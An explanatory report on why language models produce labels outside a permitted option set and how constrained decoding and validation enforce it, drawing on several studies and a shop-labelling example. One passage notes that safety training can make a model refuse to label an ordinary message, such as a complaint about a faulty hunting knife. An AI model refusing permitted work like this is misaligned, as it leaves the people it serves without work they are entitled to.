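# Why language models answer outside the permitted option set and how to enforce it

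## What counts as an answer outside the permitted options?

A large language model takes some text, called the prompt, and writes a continuation. People often use one to pick from a fixed set of answers, for example, to decide which department should handle a complaint, which candidate will win a seat, or which product in a catalogue suits a customer. The permitted answers are the task's *option set*. Models sometimes give an *out-of-set answer*, which is any answer not in the option set, such as a department that does not exist or a candidate who is not standing.

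### Six replies to one message

Suppose a shop uses a model to sort its support messages. In the prompt, the shop lists three labels, `billing`, `delivery` and `returns`, and asks for exactly one of them and nothing else. A customer writes that the kettle came on time but has a cracked lid, and asks to send it back. The shop wants `returns`. Here are six things the model might write.

| Reply | What it is | In the option set? |
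|---|---|---|
| `returns` | The right label | Yes |
| `delivery` | A permitted label, but the wrong one | Yes |
| `Return request.` | The right label in other words | Depends on the program that reads it |
| `damaged-item` | A plausible invented label | No |
| `returns, delivery` | Two labels at once | No, because the task allows one |
| `I can't help with that.` | A refusal | No |

A program reads the reply, looks the label up in a table of queues and forwards the message. If the reply is `delivery`, the message goes to the wrong desk and somebody there passes it on. The shop can estimate how often this ordinary mistake happens by checking a sample. The label `damaged-item` matches no queue, so the program may stop, drop the message, use a default queue or open a new category that nobody reads, depending on how the programmer wrote the lookup. Even with careful prompting, a model can give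 replies that break the application, according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models.

The difference also matters when measuring a model's performance. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) asked small models to sort threats to 5G networks into the six categories of STRIDE, a standard scheme for security threats. They write that some replies were "not simply incorrect; they were unusable". They calculated the F1 score (which combines the share of chosen labels that were right with the share of right labels the model found) from the usable replies only, then multiplied it by the share of replies that were usable. Among the runs without random sampling, a 1-billion-parameter model had the best raw F1, 75%. But four of its six replies were unusable, so that score was based on only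 two threats, and the adjusted score was 25%.

Whether `Return request.` counts as out-of-set depends on the program that reads the reply. A strict program accepts only the exact string. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a reply is valid if the evaluating program can extract one label from "no", "low", "medium" and "high", so some surrounding words are allowed. *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity* (2026) describes a more forgiving check, for a system that labels personal data in web traffic. It converts an unknown label into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the nearest valid label, and substitutes that label if the two are similar enough. Otherwise it rejects the unknown label. Looser checks can introduce errors. A program that searches for the word "returns" will also find it in "this is not about returns", and a nearest-label rule could turn `damaged-item`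 into `delivery`, which would hide the failure. Two studies can also report different out-of-set rates for the same replies if they use different programs to read them.

Invented labels tend to look like real ones. In *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation*, Kasliwal and Singh (2026) trained three models at eBay to tag messages between buyers and sellers with topics from a list of 112. The models occasionally produced labels that were not on the list. Most of these were sensible phrases such as `shipping-issue`, `shipping-label` and `return-issue`, which combine familiar words from the domain in the same way real labels do. A person would understand `shipping-issue`, but the list divides shipping into finer topics, so the label doesn't clearly belong to any one of them. In production, Kasliwal and Singh map the common invented labels to the nearest real topic or discard them.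 OpenAI's developer guide *Structured outputs* calls this failure "hallucinating an invalid enum value", where an enum is a field that may hold only values from a fixed list.

A reply with two labels is out-of-set only if the task allows just one. Pourhanifeh and colleagues let a threat belong to several STRIDE categories, so their option set was the 63 non-empty combinations of the six labels. They accepted replies with three categories but rejected replies that gave one combination and then revised it to another, because such replies had no single answer. They also rejected replies whose explanation contradicted the label, such as one that described spoofing but gave tampering as the final answer. That reply is not out-of-set under the definition used here, because tampering is a permitted answer, even if a doubtful one. "Invalid output" in published work is therefore often a broader category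 than "out-of-set answer", and it usually includes blank and half-finished replies.

A model may refuse to label a message because its safety training reacts to something in it, such as a complaint about a faulty hunting knife. Anthropic tells developers that a refusal comes back as a successful response with a special marker, so a monitor that counts only failed requests will miss it. OpenAI says that refusals and replies that hit the length limit may not fit the required format, even with its enforcement feature on. The shop could allow the model to decline by adding a fourth label such as `unclear`. Without one, the model can't report that no label clearly fits without leaving the permitted set.

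### A list, a rule or a record

In the shop's task the option set is a list in the prompt, and checking membership means comparing strings. Every failure is visible in the reply itself. (The list can also live elsewhere: the eBay models learned theirs from training examples.)

A rule can define the permitted set without listing its members. For example, a prompt might ask who will win a party leadership contest and restrict the answer to anyone over 35 who has not withdrawn. Applying that rule requires birth dates and news about the contest. If the model names a real politician who is 34 and spells the name correctly, the text alone won't reveal the error. An invalid answer may mean that the model misapplied the rule, or that it applied the rule correctly to outdated facts, such as when a candidate withdrew after the model's training data ended. Rules can also be ambiguous. A candidate who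 turned 35 last month is over 35 by a few weeks but not in whole years, so a checking program has to use one reading.

Sometimes an outside record, such as the official ballot, determines which options are permitted. A 50-year-old who never filed the paperwork satisfies the rule above but is not on the ballot, so a program that checks only the rule would accept the name. The usual approach is to copy the record into the prompt. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) does this for forecasting questions from Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Its prompt lists the outcomes on offer, adds "Do NOT create or invent any additional outcomes", and requires the exact names, including capitalization. The lists average about 53 outcomes per event (72,136 outcomes across 1,367 events). An invented outcome would be useless because the market offers no price for it and will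 never settle it.

Copying the permitted options into the prompt makes answers easy to check, but the copy can go out of date. If a candidate leaves the ballot on Tuesday and the prompt was written on Monday, the candidate's name still matches the list in the prompt but is no longer a permitted answer. Enforcing the copied list, however strictly, will not catch this error.

### Why an instruction cannot rule an answer out

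The shop's prompt told the model to use only three labels, but that instruction is not enough because of how a model produces text.

It works in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word, and writes them one at a time. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of all tokens it can produce, about 130,000 of them in the models that Kasliwal and Singh trained. At each step the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, including all those that would make no sense at that point. A formula called *softmax* then turns the scores into probabilities:

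$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the score of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

A decoding step then picks one token. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) illustrates this with a line of length 1 cut into pieces, one for each token, each as long as that token's probability. *Sampling* picks a uniformly random point on the line and takes the token whose piece contains it. *Greedy* choice takes the token with the longest piece. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again for the next step.

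*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov et al., 2026) uses a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores 3, 2 and 0. Suppose these are the first tokens of `returns`, `delivery` and `damaged-item`. Exponentiating the scores gives about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, so the probabilities are roughly 71%, 26% and 3.5%. Greedy decoding always picks `returns`, but sampling starts the invented label, `damaged-item`, about once in 28 draws.

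Now add a sentence to the prompt: use only the listed labels. To the model this is more text to compute scores from, so the scores change. Say the third one drops from 0 to −4. The probability of the invented label falls to about 0.07%, or one draw in 1,500. That is a large improvement, and a firmer instruction might improve it further, but $e$ raised to any finite number is greater than zero. The instruction shifts probability towards the permitted labels without setting any other answer to zero. (A computer will round an extremely small value to zero, but a prompt writer cannot count on that.)

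The common sampling settings do not change this much. *Temperature* divides all scores by a constant before softmax. A low temperature favours the leading tokens, but as Aboulalaâ points out, every token keeps some probability. Top-k and top-p do remove tokens entirely. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, often 90 or 95%. Both select tokens by probability, regardless of the option set. If `damaged-item` is the second most likely label for a message, top-p may well keep it and discard `billing`.

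Most labels run to several tokens, which gives the model several chances to leave the set. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) gives the example of two bank-support labels, `card_arrived` and `card_declined`, which share a beginning. A model that has correctly written `card_` can still finish with a word that completes neither. The probability of a label is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the ones before it, and the last factor is the probability of stopping there and not running on into something like `returns-damaged`. Adding this up over the permitted labels, and subtracting from 1, gives the *out-of-set probability*:

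$$P_{\text{out}} = 1 - \sum_{y \in S} \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid \text{prompt}, y_{<t})$$

where $S$ is the option set and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of label $y$. If 99.8% of the probability stays inside the set at the first token, and 99.7% of that stays inside at the second and last, then $0.998 \times 0.997 \approx 0.995$. The out-of-set probability is 0.5%.

At a rate of 0.5%, the shop should expect $10{,}000 \times 0.005 = 50$ out-of-set answers if it samples one reply for each of 10,000 messages, though the count would usually fall between 36 and 64 by chance. A developer who tests only 100 messages has a 61% chance ($0.995^{100}$) of seeing no out-of-set answers, and might reasonably conclude that the prompt works.

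Greedy choice would help in this example only because the risk is spread evenly. If every message has the same 0.5% chance of getting the invented label, a permitted label is always more likely, so greedy choice never leaves the set. But the same average could also come from 50 unusual messages for which the invented label is nearly certain. Greedy choice would then get all 50 wrong on every run.

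There are four ways to enforce the permitted options. A clearer prompt and further training both make permitted answers more probable, with the limit just described. During generation, constrained decoding blocks every token that cannot lead to a permitted output, which is equivalent to setting that token's score to minus infinity. After generation, a validation program checks the finished reply and accepts, repairs or rejects it.

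## How often do models leave the option set, and what raises the rate?

When only the prompt restricts a model's answers, published rates of invalid replies range from zero to well over half. These rates are hard to compare because researchers count different things as invalid.

The table below covers four studies, two of which this report has not yet described. In *SRBench*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to predict which film, beauty product or business a user would choose next, and to answer with ID numbers. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave fifteen models 2,000 short texts at a time and asked which of two labels applied to most of them.

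| Study | Models | Option set | Invalid | What happens to invalid replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasliwal and Singh | One fine-tuned 8B model | 112 topics | 0.26% of test items | In production, a program maps them to the nearest topic or discards them |
| Pourhanifeh and colleagues | Eight models, 1B to 8B | 63 combinations of six categories | 0 to 70%, depending on the setup | Left out of F1, which then shrinks in proportion |
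| Li and colleagues | Eight models | 1,682 to 150,346 item IDs | 0 to 17.52% of items | Deleted before scoring |
| Chen and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B A4B | Two labels, or −1 for a tie | 28.1% of runs | Left out of the main accuracy figure, counted as wrong in a second one |

(8B means 8 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of one task.)

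### What the rates count

The eBay figure counts only invented labels. Kasliwal and Singh's 8B model gave a label outside its 112 topics on 100 of 39,172 test items, inventing 29 different labels. That is rare, but the production system handles about 250 requests a second. At the same rate, it would invent a label every 1.6 seconds, or about 55,000 times a day, before any clean-up.

The smaller eBay models answered outside the option set less often, on 54 items for the 4B model and 42 for the 1B. They were also less accurate, so higher accuracy did not come with fewer invented options. These counts are a bit less reliable than they look, because each message in a conversation is a separate test item that includes all the earlier messages. One odd conversation can therefore account for several of the 100.

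Pourhanifeh and colleagues found the opposite effect of size in models with no training on the STRIDE task. Under greedy decoding, all six setups with a 1B model gave at least one invalid reply, compared with one of fourteen setups with an 8B model. There were only six threats, so a single invalid reply gives a rate of 16.7%. The sampled runs are more informative because they have ten replies per threat, or 60 per setup, and their highest invalid rate was 70%.

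Many of those replies contained no invented label. Some models left the answer blank, wrote "none", produced program code or a row of symbols, or stopped halfway. Others did invent a label, such as the name of a network interface or an unrelated security concept. A small model without training on the task often fails to give any label, while eBay's fine-tuned models nearly always gave one but occasionally made it up. This difference may explain why size helped in one study and not in the other.

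Chen and colleagues attribute nearly all of Gemma 4 26B A4B's 28.1% to replies that lacked the required answer, which they read as unstable formatting. They do not report that the model invented a third label. Two other models had much higher rates, DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 88.9% and MiniMax M2.7 at 95.2%, mostly because they hit a limit of 20,000 tokens per reply, including reasoning. gpt-oss-120b failed every maths run because 2,000 maths problems did not fit in its input window. Maths was one of five tasks, so this accounts for 20 percentage points of its 21.9%.

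Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the limit on reply length by raising it to 100,000 tokens for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and changing nothing else. The invalid rate fell from 33.7% to 1.1%, so nearly all of that model's failures came from the limit rather than a tendency to leave the option set.

Li and colleagues stated their option set as a range, telling the models that each ID must be an integer between 1 and the number of items. The share of listed items that were invented varied a lot by model. For films, it was 0.00% for DeepSeek-v3 and about 2% for Grok-3. It reached 16.58% for GLM-3-turbo on beauty products and 17.52% for Claude-Sonnet-4 on businesses.

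A low rate here is weak evidence that a model knows the catalogue, because if the IDs run without gaps, even a random number in the range passes. A high rate could also overstate the problem, because the program that reads the replies treats every number as an ID. There were only 1,682 films, so a release year such as 1995 would be counted as an invented film. Li and colleagues checked 1,000 replies by hand and found only five misreadings, but all the replies came from GPT-4.1, which had low rates throughout.

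GPT-4.1 left the option set more often with larger catalogues, at rates of 0.02%, 0.07% and 0.15% when the prompt held the user's full history. DeepSeek-v3's rate rose from zero to 0.25%, then fell to 0.11%. The three catalogues also differ in subject and in how much history each user has, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

### How scoring changes the reported accuracy

Suppose the shop's model sorts 100 messages and gives 80 right labels, 10 wrong but permitted ones, and 10 invented ones. If invented labels count as wrong, its accuracy is 80%. If the shop leaves them out, accuracy is 80 out of 90, or 89%. If a program swaps each invented label for the nearest permitted one, accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 90%, depending on how often the swap is right. Kasliwal and Singh use such swaps but don't report how often they are right.

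The choice can reverse a ranking. Chen and colleagues report accuracy both ways:

| Model | Invalid | Accuracy on valid runs | Accuracy with invalid runs counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.0% | 79.8% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33.7% | 75.5% | 50.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.0% | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 28.1% | 64.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.0% | 58.1% | 58.1% |

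DeepSeek-V4-Flash is almost 8 points more accurate than Grok 4.1 Fast on valid runs, but 24 points less accurate when invalid runs count as wrong. The second measure equals valid-only accuracy multiplied by the share of valid runs, to within rounding.

The stricter score, which covers all runs, is more useful to anyone who needs an answer for every input. The score on valid runs alone can still be a fair guide to how a model would perform if the cause of its invalid replies were removed. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 75.5% on valid runs under the short reply limit and 73.3% on all runs under the long limit. These two scores would not be so close if the invalid replies had clustered on the hardest inputs.

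Chen and colleagues also calculated their rates after retries, allowing up to three attempts per run and keeping the first valid reply. They used a temperature of 0, which makes repeated attempts much alike, so the retries may not have turned many invalid runs into valid ones.

An invalid rate of zero can hide failures. Qwen3.6-Plus had to give a final answer even after using up its reasoning allowance, so none of its runs were invalid. In the 14% of runs where the allowance ran out, its accuracy was 56.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. In the other runs, it was 78.4%.

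One invalid reply can cause valid replies to be discarded too. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* excludes invalid replies from its accuracy figures for 32 models. When it measures how well each model ranks the people in a story by responsibility or blame, it drops the whole story if any reply is invalid. If 1.5% of replies were invalid, independently of one another, a story with three people would be dropped about 4.4% of the time ($1 - 0.985^3$).

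Deleting invented items, as Li and colleagues do, can distort measures that seem to have nothing to do with validity. One of their measures is the average customer rating of the recommended items. For Claude-Sonnet-4 on businesses, this is 3.675 when the prompt holds only a user's five latest choices, and 3.03 when it holds the full history. It looks as if the model recommended worse businesses when it knew more about the user. But $3.675 \times (1 - 0.1752) = 3.03$, which is what would happen if every deleted item counted as zero stars. (The match also helps with a discrepancy in the paper, where the table lists the 17.52% under full histories and the text assigns it to short ones. The table is probably right.)

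### When a label disappears from the list

An option set can change, for example if the shop stops accepting returns and deletes `returns` from its prompt. In *Problem halucynacji dużych modeli językowych w zadaniach klasyfikacyjnych* ("The problem of hallucination in large language models in classification tasks"), Kapiczyński tested what a fine-tuned model does after such a deletion.

Kapiczyński fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small open model, on two tasks. In one, the model sorted short user requests from the CLINC-OOS dataset into 11 labels, including `OTHER`. In the other, it sorted texts from Aegis 2.0, a content-safety dataset, into 8 labels, including `SAFE_OTHER`. The experiment ran like this for each text:

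1. Generate 100 replies with the full list in the prompt, and find the most common label.
2. Delete that label from the prompt, along with its code and description.
3. Generate another 100 replies, and count how many still give the deleted label.

This took about 307,000 replies in all, for 1,000 requests and 531 safety texts. After the deletion, the replies divided as follows:

| Reply | Requests | Safety texts |
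|---|---|---|
| The deleted label | 37.5% | 66.2% |
| Another listed label | 51.2% | 27.9% |
| `OTHER` or `SAFE_OTHER` | 11.2% | 4.0% |
| No clear label | 0.0% | 2.0% |

The model had sorted 97.1% of requests correctly on the ordinary test with the full list, but that score did not predict what would happen when the list changed. The eBay models are also fine-tuned, and their rates of around a quarter of a percent or less were measured on an unchanged topic list. Expecting similar rates after an edit to the list would be risky.

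The rate varied widely between texts. The deleted label never came back for 420 of the 1,000 requests, but it came back more than half the time for 367. The rate also varied by label, at 83.5% for `utility`, 3.6% for `credit_cards` and 2.2% for `work`. The `credit_cards` rate may be low because `banking`, a close substitute, was still on the list.

Before the deletion, the label made up 99.7% of replies to requests and 88.5% of replies to safety texts. The prompt edit explains the fall from those rates, because the text, the model and the sampling settings stayed the same.

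The experiment doesn't show whether fine-tuning made the model keep using the label, because Kapiczyński did not run the same test on the model before fine-tuning. Kapiczyński proposes that comparison as a next step. An untuned model might behave similarly for some labels. For example, `travel` is an obvious word for a request about flights, whether or not it is on the list.

The test is also hard because the deleted label was usually the right one, at least for requests, so the model often had no good option left except `OTHER`. Kapiczyński had expected the model to switch to the catch-all labels, but it mostly didn't.

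### Reasoning, worked examples and extra demands

*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) studies reinforcement learning for reasoning, which trains a model by rewarding it for working its way to correct answers. The options here are tools the model can call, such as a weather lookup. One test offers no tools, and another offers only distractors, which are tools that can't do the job. In both, the model should say that it lacks a suitable tool.

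As reasoning training went on, the models got better at their tasks but also made more tool calls they should not have made. Training on mathematics alone, without tools, had the same effect. Comparing models with earlier versions of themselves gives stronger evidence than comparing two different products. The no-tool test is the most directly relevant to out-of-set answers because any call there is to a tool that doesn't exist, whereas calling a distractor tool is a wrong choice from the permitted set.

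*The Reasoning Trap* also reports a rise when a model merely switches from direct answers to step-by-step thinking, without further training. Results from Li and colleagues, who ran Claude-Sonnet-4 with and without its thinking mode, are more mixed. These are the shares of invented items:

| Catalogue | User history in the prompt | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Full | 0.03% | 0.10% |
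| Films | Five latest choices | 0.08% | 0.01% |
| Beauty products | Full | 1.03% | 0.88% |
| Beauty products | Five latest choices | 0.14% | 2.69% |
| Businesses | Full | 17.52% | 0.87% |
| Businesses | Five latest choices | 0.06% | 3.60% |

Thinking raised the rate in three rows and lowered it in three, and the largest change by far was a decrease. Reasoning may make a model more likely to produce something when no option fits, which is the situation the tool tests measure, but have less effect when thousands of valid options are available. Nobody has tested that explanation on these catalogues.

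Li and colleagues call the shorter histories "few-shot", a term that normally refers to worked examples in the prompt. Across all eight models, shortening the history raised the rate of invented items in 15 of 24 comparisons, lowered it in 8 and left it unchanged in 1. So having less information about the user is only weakly associated with more invented items.

The best evidence on worked examples comes from Pourhanifeh and colleagues, who ran the same models with and without four example threats and their classifications in the prompt. In the sampled runs, adding the examples raised the rate of invalid answers in six of thirteen comparisons, lowered it in three and made no difference in four. The largest rise was for Llama-3.2-1B, from 10% to 70%.

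That rise happened when the model was used with its chat template, the set of markers that show where each message starts and ends. Without the template, adding examples reduced the same model's rate from 26.7% to 16.7%. But for Foundation-Sec-8B, a model adapted to cybersecurity, adding examples without the template raised the rate from zero to 41.7%.

The examples may be part of the cause. The instructions are to list only the categories that apply, but each example marks all six categories with an X or an O. A model that copies the examples therefore disobeys the instructions, and one that mixes the two formats may write something unreadable. Examples that matched the requested format might have reduced the rate, so this result doesn't show that worked examples are harmful in general.

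Asking for several things at once gives a model more chances to fail. If each item independently has a 2% chance of being invented, a list of five contains at least one invented item 9.6% of the time ($1 - 0.98^5$). The same arithmetic applies to a prompt that sets several conditions, and a reply that must also fit a schema can fail by violating it.

Longer instructions can also improve results. Li and colleagues compared three prompts for GPT-4.1 on the business catalogue, checking 1,000 attempts with each. The model never produced a usable result when the prompt contained only the raw ID data. With a short description of the task, it succeeded 712 times. It succeeded 998 times with the fullest prompt, which included a description of each item, the permitted range of IDs and an instruction to output only a single line of numbers.

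Several things changed between the second prompt and the third, so the comparison can't show which of them helped. But most of the added conditions told the model what a valid answer looks like, rather than asking it to get more things right. Someone who only counts the instructions in a prompt can easily miss that difference.

### Voter guides and the official ballot

When a voter asks a chatbot who is running, the permitted answers are the names on the official ballot. The voter usually gives only an address, so the chatbot has to find the right ballot itself.

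In October 2026, The Washington Post asked six popular chatbots to make voter guides for addresses in every US county, and analysed more than 3,000 of the results. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports that 48% of the answers did not say which congressional district the address was in. Guides that did name a district got it wrong 22% of the time. A guide for the wrong district shows the voter real candidates from someone else's ballot.

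The failure rate again depends on how missing answers are scored. About 11% of all the guides named a wrong district ($0.52 \times 0.22$), or 59% failed if a missing district also counts as a failure. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, put "A nearly 48-percent error rate" under the headline, which treats the missing districts as the errors. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often, but only because they usually named no district. Claude and Alexa+ were wrong for more than one address in five.

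Some guides contained other kinds of errors. ChatGPT listed a US Senate race in Missouri, which had none in 2026. For an address in Wyoming, Claude gave Curt Meier and Ana Cordova as the candidates for US Senate, but Meier was running for re-election as state treasurer and Cordova was running for superintendent of public instruction. A program that checked the names against a list of all candidates in Wyoming would have accepted both, so it would need to check each name against the list for that particular race.

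Schaul and Duncan traced some of the errors to websites that the chatbots cited. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT used myvotega.com, which labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site had put the county in the wrong congressional district, and ChatGPT repeated the mistake. The man who runs the site called it "a small beta site", said he was surprised that ChatGPT had cited it, and has since fixed the error.

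In that case the model reported its source accurately. A stricter instruction to name only eligible candidates would not have helped, because the source listed those candidates as eligible. Checking the answer against the cited page would not have caught the error either, since the two agreed. The chatbot's mistake was to rely on an unofficial page instead of the election record. Many of the voter-guide sites appear to be AI-generated themselves, so a chatbot that cites them can repeat another system's errors.

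Schaul and Duncan do not say what share of the errors came from bad sources, and better sources would probably not remove all of them. Amazon said Alexa is designed to use established sources such as the Associated Press and Ballotpedia, yet Alexa+ was among the chatbots that most often gave a wrong district. Amazon later said it had found the cause, and it paused the feature. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced partnerships to supply official voting information, but their chatbots still made serious mistakes. For a chatbot to get the ballot right, the official record has to be correct and current, the system has to match the address to the right part of it, and the model has to keep each candidate with the right race.

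## What does a model do internally with the options it is given?

When Kapiczyński deleted a label from the prompt, the fine-tuned model often kept writing it. A model might store the list of options as a boundary, with every word either allowed or not. Or the list might only make the words on it more likely, leaving other words with whatever probability they get from training and the rest of the prompt.

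Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so finding some probability outside the set doesn't show whether the shop's list works as a boundary or a push. A better test is whether the model treats all unlisted words alike. If the list worked as a boundary, `refund` and `giraffe` would both get next to nothing, whereas if it worked as a push, `refund` would keep far more probability than `giraffe` because it suits a message about a cracked kettle.

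The results so far seem to show models being pushed toward particular labels outside the permitted set. The deleted labels came back at very different rates, though none of them was still on the list, and the labels that eBay's models invented were mostly sensible. Studies that measure probabilities and internal states test the two readings more directly.

### How much probability the list attracts

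*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson et al., 2023) measured the total probability that six models gave to the permitted answers. This is 1 minus the out-of-set probability. The models are old, and most are versions of GPT-3.

On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the permitted answers had a total probability of about 0% when the prompt contained neither the question nor the options. Showing the options alone raised this to 67%, but accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. Adding the question changed the total by only about 3 points but raised accuracy by about 12. The model mainly uses the options to determine which strings count as answers and the question to choose among them.

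With lettered options and one worked example, the total probability of the permitted answers came close to 100% for all six models, which is hard to distinguish from a hard limit on what the model can answer by looking only at its output. But keeping to the set did not always make a model more accurate. GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B did best when the prompt left out the options, although they then gave the permitted answers the least probability. FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003 did well only when the prompt included the options, probably because they had been trained to follow instructions.

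Newer models still leave some probability outside. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, gave ten open-weight models short scenarios that stop just before the outcome, such as "The die lands on face number". They then added up the probability of every continuation that was not a valid outcome. Averaging their figures over the ten models gives:

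| Scenario | Valid answers | Average probability outside | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | Numbers | 0.8% | 0.1% to 2.0% |
| Choice | Letters such as A and B | 3.2% | 0.9% to 6.0% |
| Coins | Results of coin flips | 4.1% | 0.8% to 7.4% |
| Statistics | Medical conditions | 8.9% | 0.0% to 24.9% |
| Preference | Two named options, such as Left and Right | 11.8% | 6.3% to 23.5% |

Mondal and colleagues describe these amounts as very low, which is fair for their purpose, since they are comparing the valid outcomes with each other. But at 11.8%, a program that samples one reply and accepts only exact strings would reject more than one reply in nine.

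Much of this probability may fall on valid answers written in another form. Mistral-Small-24B had the highest figure, 24.9%, and tended to put asterisks before the diagnosis to make it bold. In the dice scenario, "five" counts as outside the permitted set because the valid answer is "5".

### When two words share one meaning

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when several strings, called surface forms, express the same answer. In one example, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". The sensible option is "whirlpool bath", but a model is much more likely to write "bathtub". Because probabilities add up to 1, the probability assigned to "bathtub" is unavailable to "whirlpool bath", and the model may rank "puddle" higher.

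The same thing could happen in the shop. Suppose the model gives these probabilities for the cracked kettle:

| Label | On the list? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| `delivery` | Yes | 35% |
| `returns` | Yes | 30% |
| `refund` | No | 28% |
| `billing` | Yes | 2% |
| Anything else | No | 5% |

If `returns` and `refund` express the same idea here, their combined probability is 58%, well above that of `delivery`. But if the shop samples a reply, it gets an out-of-set answer 33% of the time, usually `refund`. If it takes the most probable permitted label, it gets `delivery`, which is wrong. Splitting the probability between two words for the same idea can therefore cause either an out-of-set answer or a wrong label, depending on how the program picks the answer.

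Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing each option's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt, one that suggests the type of task but leaves out the question:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid \text{question})}{P(y \mid \text{neutral prompt})}$$

Suppose that after a neutral prompt `delivery` has 20% and `returns` has 5%. Dividing by these gives scores of $35/20 = 1.75$ and $30/5 = 6$, so `returns` ranks higher. With the largest GPT-3 model, this correction raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC Easy, another science set. The correction only re-ranks the listed options and doesn't change the model's probabilities, so it wouldn't stop the model from writing `refund`.

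To check that competition was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed some questions. The original task compares endings for "The bar closed because", such as "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". The reversed task compares how likely "the bar closed" is after each of them, so the model always scores the same string, which has no competing wordings. In one example, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" made the ending about 55 times less likely in the original task (assuming natural logarithms) but made almost no difference in the reversed one.

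They conclude that competition is the main reason plain probabilities do worse than corrected ones, but the overall results are less clear than that example. Reversing the questions raised the accuracy of plain probabilities for four of eight models, lowered it for three and left one unchanged. If competition were the main reason, most of the models should have improved. However, the reversed sentences are also a little less natural, which may have hidden some of the gain.

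In their 2023 paper, Wiegreffe and colleagues worked out when competition cannot matter. Suppose the top two permitted answers have probabilities of 55% and 35%, which leaves 10% for everything else. Even if that whole 10% belonged to synonyms of the second answer, it would only reach 45%. In general, competition cannot change which permitted answer comes first if

$$P_{\text{out}} < P(\text{first}) - P(\text{second})$$

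The shop's example fails this test, because 33% is more than the 5-point gap between `delivery` and `returns`. But when models trained to follow instructions were given the options and two worked examples in the prompt, competition could have affected at most 5% of the questions in each of three datasets. Holtzman and colleagues' correction generally made the two strongest models less accurate.

So competition matters less here than in choosing between options listed in the prompt. It is still a plausible explanation for invented labels such as eBay's `shipping-issue`, which compete with real topics of similar meaning. This is an inference from the labels themselves, and confirming it would require the models' probabilities.

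### What worked examples contribute

Before most models could follow detailed instructions well, people usually showed them the permitted labels by putting solved examples in the prompt. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested which parts of these examples matter, using six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters and usually 16 examples per prompt.

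Giving the examples random labels from the real set, so that many were wrong, lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points. (One model, GPT-J, lost nearly 10 on classification when every label was wrong.) Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by a further 5 to 16 points. The models could apparently manage without correct labels, but they benefited from examples that showed what kinds of label the task uses.

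The larger loss appeared only when the model had to predict the label from the text. Min and colleagues also ran the models in reverse, measuring how probable the text was given each label, and random words then lowered accuracy by 0 to 2 points. This makes sense if the examples mainly help a model produce the right kind of label, since in reverse it doesn't have to produce one. Min and colleagues scored a fixed set of candidate labels, so their figures don't measure how often a model would have invented a label.

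Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, let models write freely and sorted the replies into three groups: outside the set of labels, inside it but worded in a way the program can't read, and readable. They then compared each reply with and without five examples in the prompt, and split the change in accuracy into three parts. The part due to *label space* is

$$\frac{n(\text{outside} \to \text{right}) - n(\text{right} \to \text{outside})}{N}$$

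where $N$ is the number of test items. *Label format* uses the same formula for unreadable wordings, and *discrimination* uses it for readable but wrong labels. If the shop added examples to its prompt and tested 100 messages, the results might be:

| Part | Replies that become right | Replies that stop being right | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label space (such as `damaged-item`) | 12 | 2 | +10 points |
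| Label format (such as `Return request.`) | 8 | 1 | +7 points |
| Discrimination (such as `delivery`) | 5 | 6 | −1 point |

Accuracy rises by 16 points here, although the model becomes slightly worse at telling the permitted labels apart. Long and colleagues found a similar pattern in four models on nine classification datasets. Label space and format always helped, but the effect of discrimination was unstable, and on every dataset it was negative for at least one model.

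This helps explain the earlier result from Min and colleagues. When Long and colleagues put wrong labels in the examples, discrimination fell sharply, but the examples still moved about as many replies into the permitted set. Overall accuracy fell much less because most of the benefit came from moving replies into that set.

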